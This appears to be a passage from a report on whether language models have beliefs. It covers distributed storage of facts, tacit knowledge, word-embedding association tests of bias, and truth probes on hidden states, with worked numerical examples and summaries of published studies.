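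The earlier made-up network with four weights, given new numbers, shows that it is at least possible. France is still (1, 1) and Italy (1, −1), but Paris is now (6, 2) and Rome (2, 4). The network computes its first output number with the weights 4 and 2, and its second with the weights 3 and −1. Given France, it produces 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is Paris. Given Italy, it produces 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, which is Rome. Both facts depend on all four weights, yet each weight is the sum of two parts:

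| Weight | Whole network | Part for France | Part for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Second input to first output | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| First input to second output | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second input to second output | −1 | 1 | −2 |

If we subtract the part for France, the network no longer gives Paris for France but still gives Rome for Italy, just as Henry forgot about the keys and nothing else. Removing that part doesn't affect the answer for Italy because, when the input is Italy, it contributes only 3 − 3 = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0. Items of information can therefore be separate even when they are spread over many weights.

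This works because the vectors for France and Italy are at right angles. If Spain is added as (1, 0), the part for France contributes 3 and 1 to every answer about Spain. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by single stored items comes from superposition, the storing of many items in the same weights, and not from distribution. The four-weight example suggests that even superposition is harmless until the items interfere. A large network has far more room to keep interference small, but it also has far more to store. Network A also has hidden units, so its weights need not split up as neatly as the four in this example.

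Other replies looked at patterns of activity instead of weights. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, treated the numbers in a network as standing for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. On this view, the concept of a dog is a pattern across many units rather than a single unit. The philosopher Andy Clark pointed to cluster analysis, which groups inputs by how similar their hidden patterns are. Researchers had applied it to NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, and found that vowels fell into one group and consonants into another. Versions of NETtalk with different weights had similar groupings. So networks whose weights look unrelated can have something in common at a higher level, contrary to what Ramsey and colleagues concluded from their own networks.

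A critic might make this reply by identifying the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern that "Dogs have fur" produces across Network A's four hidden units. But that pattern exists only when the sentence is the input, while a standing belief, such as that kangaroos are marsupials, can last for years. Some critics therefore identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues replied that all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so if Clouseau's memory were like Network A, nobody could say that his disposition concerning the train caused his conclusion while his disposition concerning the hotel played no part.

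Other critics rejected the premise that everyday psychology assumes a particular design of the mind. Radu Bogdan argued that it is a practice for sharing information about other people. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan 1995) defended a minimal version of everyday psychology that could be true even if the mind is a connectionist network. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can easily accept this, but it is harder for representationalists, who hold that beliefs are internal representations.

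Alice's case is still difficult for these critics. Dispositionalists could try to identify her reason by asking whether she would have gone to the office if her assistant had been away. But she might have gone anyway to send her e-mail, so the answer doesn't settle why she went today. They can say that there is no further fact about her reason in such cases, but most of us take for granted that there is one.

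### What separable directions change

Since then, researchers have found many directions in the hidden states of language models that correspond to something recognisable. These include the features that sparse autoencoders extract and, if the probing results hold up, truth directions. When researchers strengthen or suppress such a direction, the output often changes as one would expect from its label. This is much better evidence than the critics had in 1990. Ramsey and colleagues wanted a serious reason to think that networks encode things separately, and there now is one for concepts. It also makes sense to ask whether such a feature was active in a given run and whether it affected the output.

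However, the argument was about propositions, and most of these features stand for concepts. A truth direction does apply to whole sentences, but the same direction applies to all of them. It works much like Network A's output unit, which gives a high value to both "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills". Finding a truth direction would suggest that a model marks sentences as true, but not that it stores the fact about fur separately from the fact about gills.

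The objection about lasting beliefs still applies. These directions are in hidden states, so at best they are evidence of occurrent beliefs. Separate standing beliefs would require separable structure in the weights. Experiments that edit single facts in the weights are relevant here, but an edit that changes one answer and leaves the others mostly unchanged doesn't show that the weights divide completely into separate facts.

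Transformers do weaken another objection. Ramsey and colleagues pointed out that a network has only one pattern of activation at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs at once. That was true of Network A, but a transformer has a hidden state at every position in the text. Suppose a prompt says that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, then asks whether the butler is lying. The two statements occupy different positions, and attention can take a lot from one and little from the other. Attention adds up the contributions from different positions, so a researcher can measure how much each one contributed to the hidden state that produces the answer. It therefore makes sense to ask of facts in the prompt, as Ramsey and colleagues asked of Clouseau's beliefs, which one led to the conclusion. That question is much harder to answer for facts that a model learned in training.

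### Tacit knowledge

In the same year, the philosopher Martin Davies asked whether a network could know a rule. The strongest way to know a rule is to have it written out internally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes a description of this as the received view about grammar, on which speakers have an explicit internal representation of their language's rules. The weakest way is just to conform to the rule. A network that answers "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy conforms to the rule "name the capital", but it conforms equally well to "name the largest city". Asking it about Australia, whose capital is not its largest city, would distinguish the two rules, but it would not explain why the network gives the answers it does.

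Davies's tacit knowledge lies in between. The rule is not written out anywhere, but it corresponds to a structure inside the system that causes the behaviour. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked how anyone could tell which of several rules guides a speaker if all of them fit what the speaker says. Budding explains that, on Davies's account, one can tell by finding out which structure causes the speaker's behaviour. Davies sets three requirements for tacit knowledge, which the example of France's capital can illustrate.

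Semantic description requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. "The capital of France is" and "Paris" do.

Causal systematicity requires a system to process inputs that share a pattern of meaning through the same internal mechanism. For example, "The capital of France is", "France's seat of government is in" and "The French capital is called" should all lead to "Paris" through one mechanism. A network that had memorised each prompt separately might give the same answers, but it would not meet the requirement. Researchers can distinguish the two networks by intervening on them. Changing the shared mechanism should change all the answers about France's capital but not those about Germany's, whereas changing one memorised link should change the answer to only one prompt.

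Syntactic structure is about how inputs reach that mechanism. Davies uses "syntax" to mean the physical properties of an input that determine what it causes, not grammar. All the prompts about France's capital must share some such property, or there would be no reason for them all to reach the same mechanism.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail this last requirement. He relied on Smolensky's observation that the same word gets a different pattern in different contexts, so that "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee" need not share any exact pattern. Without a shared property, there is no guarantee of the shared mechanism that tacit knowledge requires.

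### Whether transformers meet the requirements

Budding argues that transformers can have tacit knowledge after all. She takes the condition of semantic description to be met because the inputs and outputs are words that conventionally refer to things. This condition is easy to meet, since a printed table of countries and capitals would also meet it.

She relaxes Davies's requirement of syntactic structure. Inputs with similar meanings don't need an identical property, she says, as long as the model gives them nearby vectors and their nearness leads to similar processing. Her "word embeddings" already include context, so she mostly means what this report calls hidden states. She could have made a stronger claim about a transformer's first step, where input embeddings ignore context and every occurrence of the token "France" therefore has the identical property Davies requires. "The French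 capital" doesn't contain that token, so the relaxed requirement is still needed there.

Similarity between vectors is probably not enough for causal systematicity, which requires that the right inputs actually go through the same mechanism. France and Germany are similar kinds of thing, so their vectors tend to be similar, but a prompt about one must not produce the capital of the other. A sentence and its negation also share nearly all their words. The model has to treat some nearby vectors alike and others differently, and the distance between two vectors doesn't determine which.

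Budding relies on a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited facts in the weights of GPT-J, an early language model. Each edit was meant to change one association, and the edits mostly carried over to paraphrases without changing unrelated facts. For example, a model edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France should say so however the question is worded, but should not name Berlin as the capital of every country. Budding takes results of this kind as preliminary evidence of a common cause.

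She notes that the edits sometimes failed to carry over and sometimes affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that editing other places in the network worked about as well as editing the place where the fact seemed to be, so the experiment may not have located the common cause. And if the model had originally stored France's capital in several places, a strong new association added at a point that all the prompts pass through might override every one of them. The answers would then change together even though the original answers had no common cause. The results count against the idea that the model memorised every wording separately, but they fit more than one account of how the fact was stored.

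### Tacit knowledge without belief

Even if Budding is right that a model has tacit knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, the model might not believe it, a question Budding sets aside. A model may have this tacit knowledge without having the concept of a capital or any justification, and it may not be able to use the knowledge outside the task that produced it.

Human psychology has many examples of information that guides us without being something we believe. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) calls the states that carry this information subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. In experiments by Béla Julesz, people looked at two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, they saw that section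 in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems had measured the shift, but they were unaware of it and couldn't say why the section looked closer or further away.

Stich thinks two things separate beliefs from such states. One is access, since people can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. The other is inferential integration, which means that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. If you believe a rule of grammar, and also believe that Chomsky is mistaken if the rule holds, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If the rule is only stored in the part of your mind that processes language, you won't draw that conclusion, however well you speak.

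The philosopher Gareth Evans made a similar point by comparing a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's disposition only leads it to avoid the food, but the person can use the belief to avoid the food, warn a friend or murder an enemy, depending on what else they believe and want.

Finding that a hidden state takes part in something like inference would not show that the state is a belief. Gilbert Harman argued that seeing involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that even these stimulations are therefore beliefs. Stich agrees that there may well be inference at that level, but concludes that some states involved in inference are not beliefs. Anyone who doubts that the intermediate results in a language model are beliefs can reply in the same way.

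So a model could have tacit knowledge of France's capital without believing anything about it. It might reliably complete sentences about the capital, in any wording, through a single mechanism, and still be unable to use that knowledge to work out where a foreign embassy is or which airport a diplomat should fly to. There is some evidence that models can make inferences of this kind. Budding reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin said that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. One such answer is suggestive, but integration in Stich's sense would require a great many inferences, including ones that no training text spells out.

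Access is harder to test. Asking a model for the capital of France shows whether it can report the answer, but the question may also create the state it was meant to detect. Stich discusses a human case, an experiment by E. H. Hess in which men found a photograph of a girl more attractive when her pupils had been enlarged, though they couldn't say what had changed. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich suggests that the question would then have produced a new belief, with help from the subdoxastic state, rather than brought an old one to mind. A model that answers correctly when asked may likewise not have been using the information before.

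Access and integration usually go together in people, but a state could have one without the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later essay with the same title as Stich's, imagines someone who can consciously judge that a rule of grammar holds but never infers from it that Chomsky is mistaken. If conscious access is what makes a state a belief, this person believes the rule but fails to reason from it. On that view, no experiment on inference could settle whether a language model has beliefs, because the answer would depend on whether the model is conscious. If integration is what matters, researchers can look for beliefs in a model without first settling whether it is conscious.

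## Associations between words in embeddings and human implicit attitudes

Associations between words are among the simplest features of language models that people have compared to beliefs. For example, the vector for "doctor" may be closer to the vector for "man" than to the vector for "woman". People have similar associations, and many sincerely reject the stereotypes that their associations seem to reflect. Philosophers disagree about whether such people believe the stereotypes, and the same disagreement arises for language models.

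### How words come to lie close together

Researchers made word vectors long before today's chatbots existed. GloVe, a program from 2014, gives each word one vector, based on counts of the other words that occur near it. "Tea" and "coffee" both often occur near "cup", "hot" and "drink", so GloVe gives them similar vectors even if the two seldom occur together.

A word's GloVe vector is the same in every context, like a language model's input embedding. A language model learns its input embeddings differently, by adjusting them to predict the next token, but the effect is similar. Similar text follows "a cup of tea" and "a cup of coffee", and giving the two words similar vectors is an easy way for the model to make similar predictions after both.

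The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), this is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. Each vector has a length of √10, so the cosine is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at right angles have 0, and opposite vectors have −1.

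A high cosine means that two words occur in similar contexts, not necessarily that they have similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but their vectors tend to be close because the words fit into many of the same sentences.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists measure human associations with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. People sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairings. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of association.

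Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

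The effect size compares the two target lists:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the target words

Suppose X is "doctor" and "engineer", Y is "nurse" and "teacher", A contains male words and B contains female words. The cosines here are invented:

| Target word | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
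| doctor | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| engineer | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| teacher | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The average score is 0.15 for X and −0.05 for Y, a difference of 0.20. Dividing this by the standard deviation, about 0.14, gives an effect size of about 1.4. The maximum is 2, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

The effect size depends only on how the two lists of occupations differ, so this result doesn't mean that "doctor" is closer to the male words. If every cosine with the female words were 0.30 higher, all four occupations would be closer to the female words, but the effect size would still be 1.4. Bryson (2017) makes the same point about the human test. It compares one pair of groupings with the opposite pair, so it doesn't quite measure whether people find flowers more pleasant than insects.

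Caliskan and her co-authors ran their test on GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each, built from 840 billion tokens of web text. They reproduced all eight human results that they tried, including these:

| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
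| European-American names, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

They warn that the two columns are not directly comparable, because the 1.35 for flowers comes from the reaction times of 32 people and the 1.50 comes from the scores of 50 words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the word-vector test systematically overestimates bias.

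It is also unclear whose attitude the vectors would reflect. In an earlier draft called *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) compare the result to an average over everyone who wrote the text, which hides how individuals differ. Those people wrote down both opinions they held openly and assumptions they never noticed. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out that the test therefore measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias.

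The vectors contain some accurate information about the job market. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women.

### Associations in hidden states

A word in a modern language model has a different hidden state in every sentence, which makes the test harder to apply. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) put the words into template sentences and compared the vectors for whole sentences in seven models. The results were mixed and sometimes odd. An early GPT model showed no significant link between gender and mathematics versus the arts (p = 0.89), but it showed a strongly significant one when science replaced mathematics (p = 0.0001). In BERT, another early model, the link was significant for mathematics (p = 0.00001)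 but not for science (p = 0.14). If either model had a settled association between men and technical subjects, its two tests should have agreed.

The template sentences may have been part of the problem, since they carry some meaning themselves. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) therefore used the hidden state at the word itself. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes a later method that takes each word's embeddings from 10,000 random Reddit sentences and combines the effect sizes over many contexts. With one version of this method, the effect in the model RoBERTa was close to 0.5, which counts as medium. This figure is an average, so the association may be strong in some sentences and absent in others.

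These associations also turned out to be poor predictors of what systems do. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared scores on the word-vector test with bias in working applications, across several tasks and languages. The two rose together only in very restricted settings, and in many cases there was no correlation or a negative one. This counts against treating the associations as beliefs, because a belief is supposed to affect behaviour.

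### Models that reject stereotypes and still pair the words

Developers train chatbots not to endorse stereotypes, and Lin and Li (2025) note in *Implicit Bias in LLMs* that the models do very well on tests that ask about bias directly. GPT-4, for instance, overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used indirect questions to test eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

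Their first task was a text version of the IAT. The model is given a shuffled list of words and asked to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that are about family, plus the share of Ben's that are about work, minus 1. If the model gives Julia five of the seven family words and two of the seven work words, and gives Ben the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype completely, and 0 means it showed no bias.

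In the second task, the model makes a decision. In one prompt, it writes profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. A score of 0.5 on this task means no bias, and 1 means that every decision follows the stereotype.

The average was 0.24 on the word task and 0.65 on the decision task. The article reports bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each task, though the supplementary tables for the main run count 15 for words and 16 for decisions. Models differed a lot on the word task, from 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus. Some of Bai and colleagues' averages across models are:

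| Stereotype | Word task (0 = no bias) | Decision task (0.5 = no bias) |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" with bad and good words | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Dark and light skin | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Names typical of Black people | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Names typical of Asian people | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Women with family, men with careers | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Women with humanities, men with science | 0.30 | 0.67 |

A single belief about Black people can't easily explain the first three rows. In some runs, the models assigned the word "black" to nearly all the negative words, but they showed no such tendency with Black people's names. The word task may reflect the many negative uses of "black" and "dark" that have nothing to do with people, as in "a black day". Yet Black people's names produced some of the strongest bias in decisions, despite producing none on the word task.

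Bai and colleagues did find a link between the tasks when GPT-4 completed both in one prompt. For each one-point rise in the word score, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. However, the model's own word pairings were already in the text when it made the decision, so it may just have chosen what fit them. The researchers also compared the word task with an association test on vectors and found a moderate correlation of 0.36. They had no access to GPT-4's hidden states, so they took the vectors from two other OpenAI models.

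Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word task on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before. They wanted to know whether bias would fall if a model wrote out its reasoning before answering:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
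| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the more informative of the two large drops because it compares one model with reasoning off and on, while the GPT row compares GPT-4.1 with o3. Apsel and Jones then tried words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral although it mostly occurs near words for bad things, like "damage" and "illness". Reasoning didn't reduce those associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. The drop for stereotypes may come from training that taught some models to recognise and avoid them.

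*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used the word task on GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to study attitudes to a Dutch urban way of speaking. It ran the prompts both with and without naming the variety, because Bui and colleagues had found in 2025 that naming one makes models' answers more biased. Their finding suggests that mentioning a group openly doesn't always reduce bias.

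### Alief, belief or something in between

People's explicit answers can also differ from their associations. Many who say that men and women are equally suited to careers are still slower on the IAT when female names share a key with career words, and the correlation between implicit and explicit measures is weak. Psychologists used to treat the IAT as a measure of hidden personal attitudes. Apsel and Jones describe a newer view that it mostly reflects regularities people have absorbed from their surroundings, whether or not they endorse them. On this view, people's associations would be rather like GloVe's.

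Psychologists also dispute how well IAT scores predict behaviour. In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues pooled the existing studies and found an average correlation of about 0.27. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues put it at about 0.15 for racial and ethnic bias. These correlations mean that the scores account for about 7% and 2% of the variation in behaviour, respectively. Small effects can add up over millions of decisions, but one person's score is a weak predictor of what that person will do.

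The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such associations aliefs rather than beliefs. A visitor to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believes it will hold but trembles anyway, because the sight of the drop automatically sets off fear and an urge to step back. Similarly, on her view, someone who rejects a stereotype but still reacts in line with it believes in equality and has a conflicting alief.

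On this distinction, GPT-4's rejection of the stereotype would be its belief and its word pairings would be its alief. Claude's score fell when it reasoned, which fits well because reflection is supposed to favour belief over alief, but the scores for Gemini and Llama hardly changed. An alief also includes a feeling and a readiness to act, which a word vector doesn't have. We can treat GPT-4's rejection of the stereotype as a belief only if training changed more than what it says when asked.

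Eric Mandelbaum argues that implicit attitudes are beliefs, although people may be unaware of them. His main reason is that these attitudes respond to inference. If you dislike someone and learn that they dislike a third person, you may come to like the third person. If implicit attitudes were mere associations, you should like the third person less, since you have connected them with two bad things.

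GloVe's vectors cannot pass a test like this, because they don't change when someone presents an argument. A chatbot might pass, since it would probably give Julia the word "management" if told that she runs the company and Ben looks after the children. But that would only show that the model can reason about this Julia and this Ben, not that the original pairing came from a belief about women and men.

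Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief allows for in-between cases. He gives the example of Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark. He says that she neither quite believes the races are equally intelligent nor quite fails to believe it. GPT-4 seems similar, because it rejects the claim about women managers but gives the management workshop to Ben, and it shows less bias when it has to judge one person at a time.

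Schwitzgebel's reading probably fits the mixed results best of the three, though the word pairings add little to the case for it. The IAT measures how people respond before they have time to think, whereas a model writes its pairings openly, on request. The prompt gives the model two names and a list of words, with no other basis for choosing. A person who knew the stereotype and thought it false might fill in the list the same way, assuming that this was the task. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests directly. The decisions are better evidence about dispositions, since users do ask models to recommend people for jobs.

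### What an association leaves out

Even a strong association between "doctor" and "man" is not the claim that doctors are men. Many sentences would bring the two words closer together, including "Most doctors are men", "The doctor examined the man" and "People wrongly assume that a doctor must be a man". "Doctors are not men" would do so about as well as "Doctors are men". The cosine between the words therefore can't be used to tell these two claims apart, even though anyone who believed one would have to reject the other.

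Cosine similarity is also symmetrical. The cosine of "doctor" with "man" is the same as that of "man" with "doctor", but "All doctors are men" and "All men are doctors" are different claims. And a cosine of 0.40 between two words is not a credence of 0.40, because a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, and a pair of words is not a proposition.

Only a proposition can be true or false, or serve as a premise in reasoning. If you believe that all doctors are men and learn that Ana is a doctor, you have to conclude that Ana is a man or give up the belief. Nothing follows about Ana from a cosine similarity of 0.40 between two word vectors. If half of all doctors are women, the belief is false, but the cosine is still a good summary of the text it came from, though it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about doctors.

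An association can still affect what a model writes. After "The doctor said that", a model may give "he" a higher probability than "she", partly because "doctor" may be nearer to male words. This preference could instead come from something more like an opinion about how many doctors are men, and a test that only pairs words cannot distinguish an association from an opinion. Researchers have to look at whole sentences to find an opinion, since "Most doctors are men" and "Most men are doctors" contain the same words but mean different things.

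## Reading truth and falsehood from hidden states

Researchers study a model's hidden states to find out whether it treats a whole sentence as true. Since 2022, they have trained many probes on these states to separate true statements from false ones. The probes usually do well on statements that resemble their training data, but it has been much harder to show that they detect truth.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

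Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built one of the early truth probes in 2023. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, the pair assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They then trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of OPT, an early open model. They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, because a probe that had only learned something about animals would fail on a test about cities.

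Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model. On topics missing from their training data, the probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, where guessing would get about half right. This looked like good evidence for a general marker of truth, but nearly all of the statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore added negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested again:

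| Test statements | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Science facts | Other topics, affirmative | 81–83% |
| Negated science facts | Other topics, affirmative | 37–41% |
| Negated science facts | All topics, affirmative, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

The last row is surprising, because those probes' training data included the affirmative version of every test statement and hundreds of other sentences with "not". The middle row is more informative, because those probes did worse than a probe that simply couldn't handle negation, which would get about half the answers right. They had probably picked up something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

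### How "not" can reverse a probe's scores

A made-up hidden state with two numbers shows how this could happen. The first number, the truth component, is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second indicates whether the place names belong together. It is 2 if the sentence pairs Paris with France and −2 if it pairs Paris with Italy, with or without a "not". The two numbers therefore have the same sign in sentences without "not", such as "Paris is in France" (true), and opposite signs in sentences with it, such as "Paris is not in France" (false).

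A simple way to build a probe is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from the average for the true ones. With only the two affirmative sentences, that gives (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). This is the same direction as (1, 2), so the probe's score is the first number plus twice the second:

| Statement | Hidden state | Score after affirmative training | Score after training on all four |
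|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. Its score on negated sentences depends on the relative size of the two components. If the truth component has size *g* and the other has size *a*, a true negated statement scores *g*² − *a*², which here is 1 − 4 = −3. If both had size 1, the score would be 0, which favors neither answer. If *a* were 0.5, the score would be 0.75 and the classification would be correct. Real hidden states vary for other reasons too, so an accuracy of around 40% on negated statements is more realistic than 0%.

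Training the probe on all four sentences solves the problem. The second number then cancels out, so the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), and the probe uses only the first number.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that real models have this kind of structure. They approximated each hidden state as a sum:

hidden state ≈ topic average + truth × **g** + truth × polarity × **p**

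Truth is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and polarity is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector **g** is a general truth direction, and **p** is a direction whose relation to truth depends on polarity. Truth times polarity is 1 for both "Paris is in France" (1 × 1) and "Paris is not in France" (−1 × −1). Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already suggested that a feature such as the close association between Beijing and China might mislead probes in this way.

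Bürger and his co-authors used AUROC to measure how well each direction separates true statements from false ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. In Llama 3 8B, the general direction reached 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. The other direction scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The same pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families. The general direction also worked for German translations and for statements joined by "and" or "or".

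These two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the raw hidden states. Most of the variation reflects other things, so a probe could easily pick up a feature that merely correlates with truth.

### Probes trained without labels

Researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for finding truth from its logical structure alone.

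They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From the hidden state of each "yes" text they subtracted the average over all the "yes" texts, and they did the same for "no". This was meant to remove the difference between the two words and leave the difference between a right and a wrong answer. A probe then gave each text a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusted the probe to minimise this quantity:

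loss = (*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no))²

The first term is 0 when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises indecision:

| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
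| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula does not include the correct answers. A probe that is always wrong has the same loss as one that is always right, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the better result. Accuracy therefore could not fall below 50%.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction for favouring one answer over the other, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. This raised hopes of reading the right answer from a model's hidden states even when the model was giving a wrong one.

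Levinstein and Herrmann got much worse results when they tried the method on plain statements paired with their negations. Their probes had a loss close to 0 but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though the method subtracts the averages to prevent this.

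Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the same problem arises for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If a probe gives *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't, the two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is 0. A perfect animal detector therefore minimizes the loss just as well as a perfect truth detector.

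The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what training does find. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and asked whether each review was positive. The method worked well on the ordinary prompts. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, each prompt included Alice's opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review.

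Plots of the data showed that the hidden states still contained information about the reviews, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text thinks. Logical consistency can't separate the two, because Alice's opinions can be consistent too.

### Whether the model uses a truth direction

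A probe might find a direction that tracks truth but doesn't affect what the model writes. Marks and Tegmark tested this in Llama 2 models by changing the hidden states. To find which states to change, they gave a model some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced individual hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. Replacing the states at the end of the statement and at its full stop made the answer "TRUE" more likely, even though the prompt still named Chicago.

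They next took truth directions from statements about cities and added them to the hidden states at those positions while the model judged statements about Spanish words. The question was whether the model would now label "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true. They measured how far the answers moved:

effect = (new result for false statements − old result) ÷ (result for true statements − old result)

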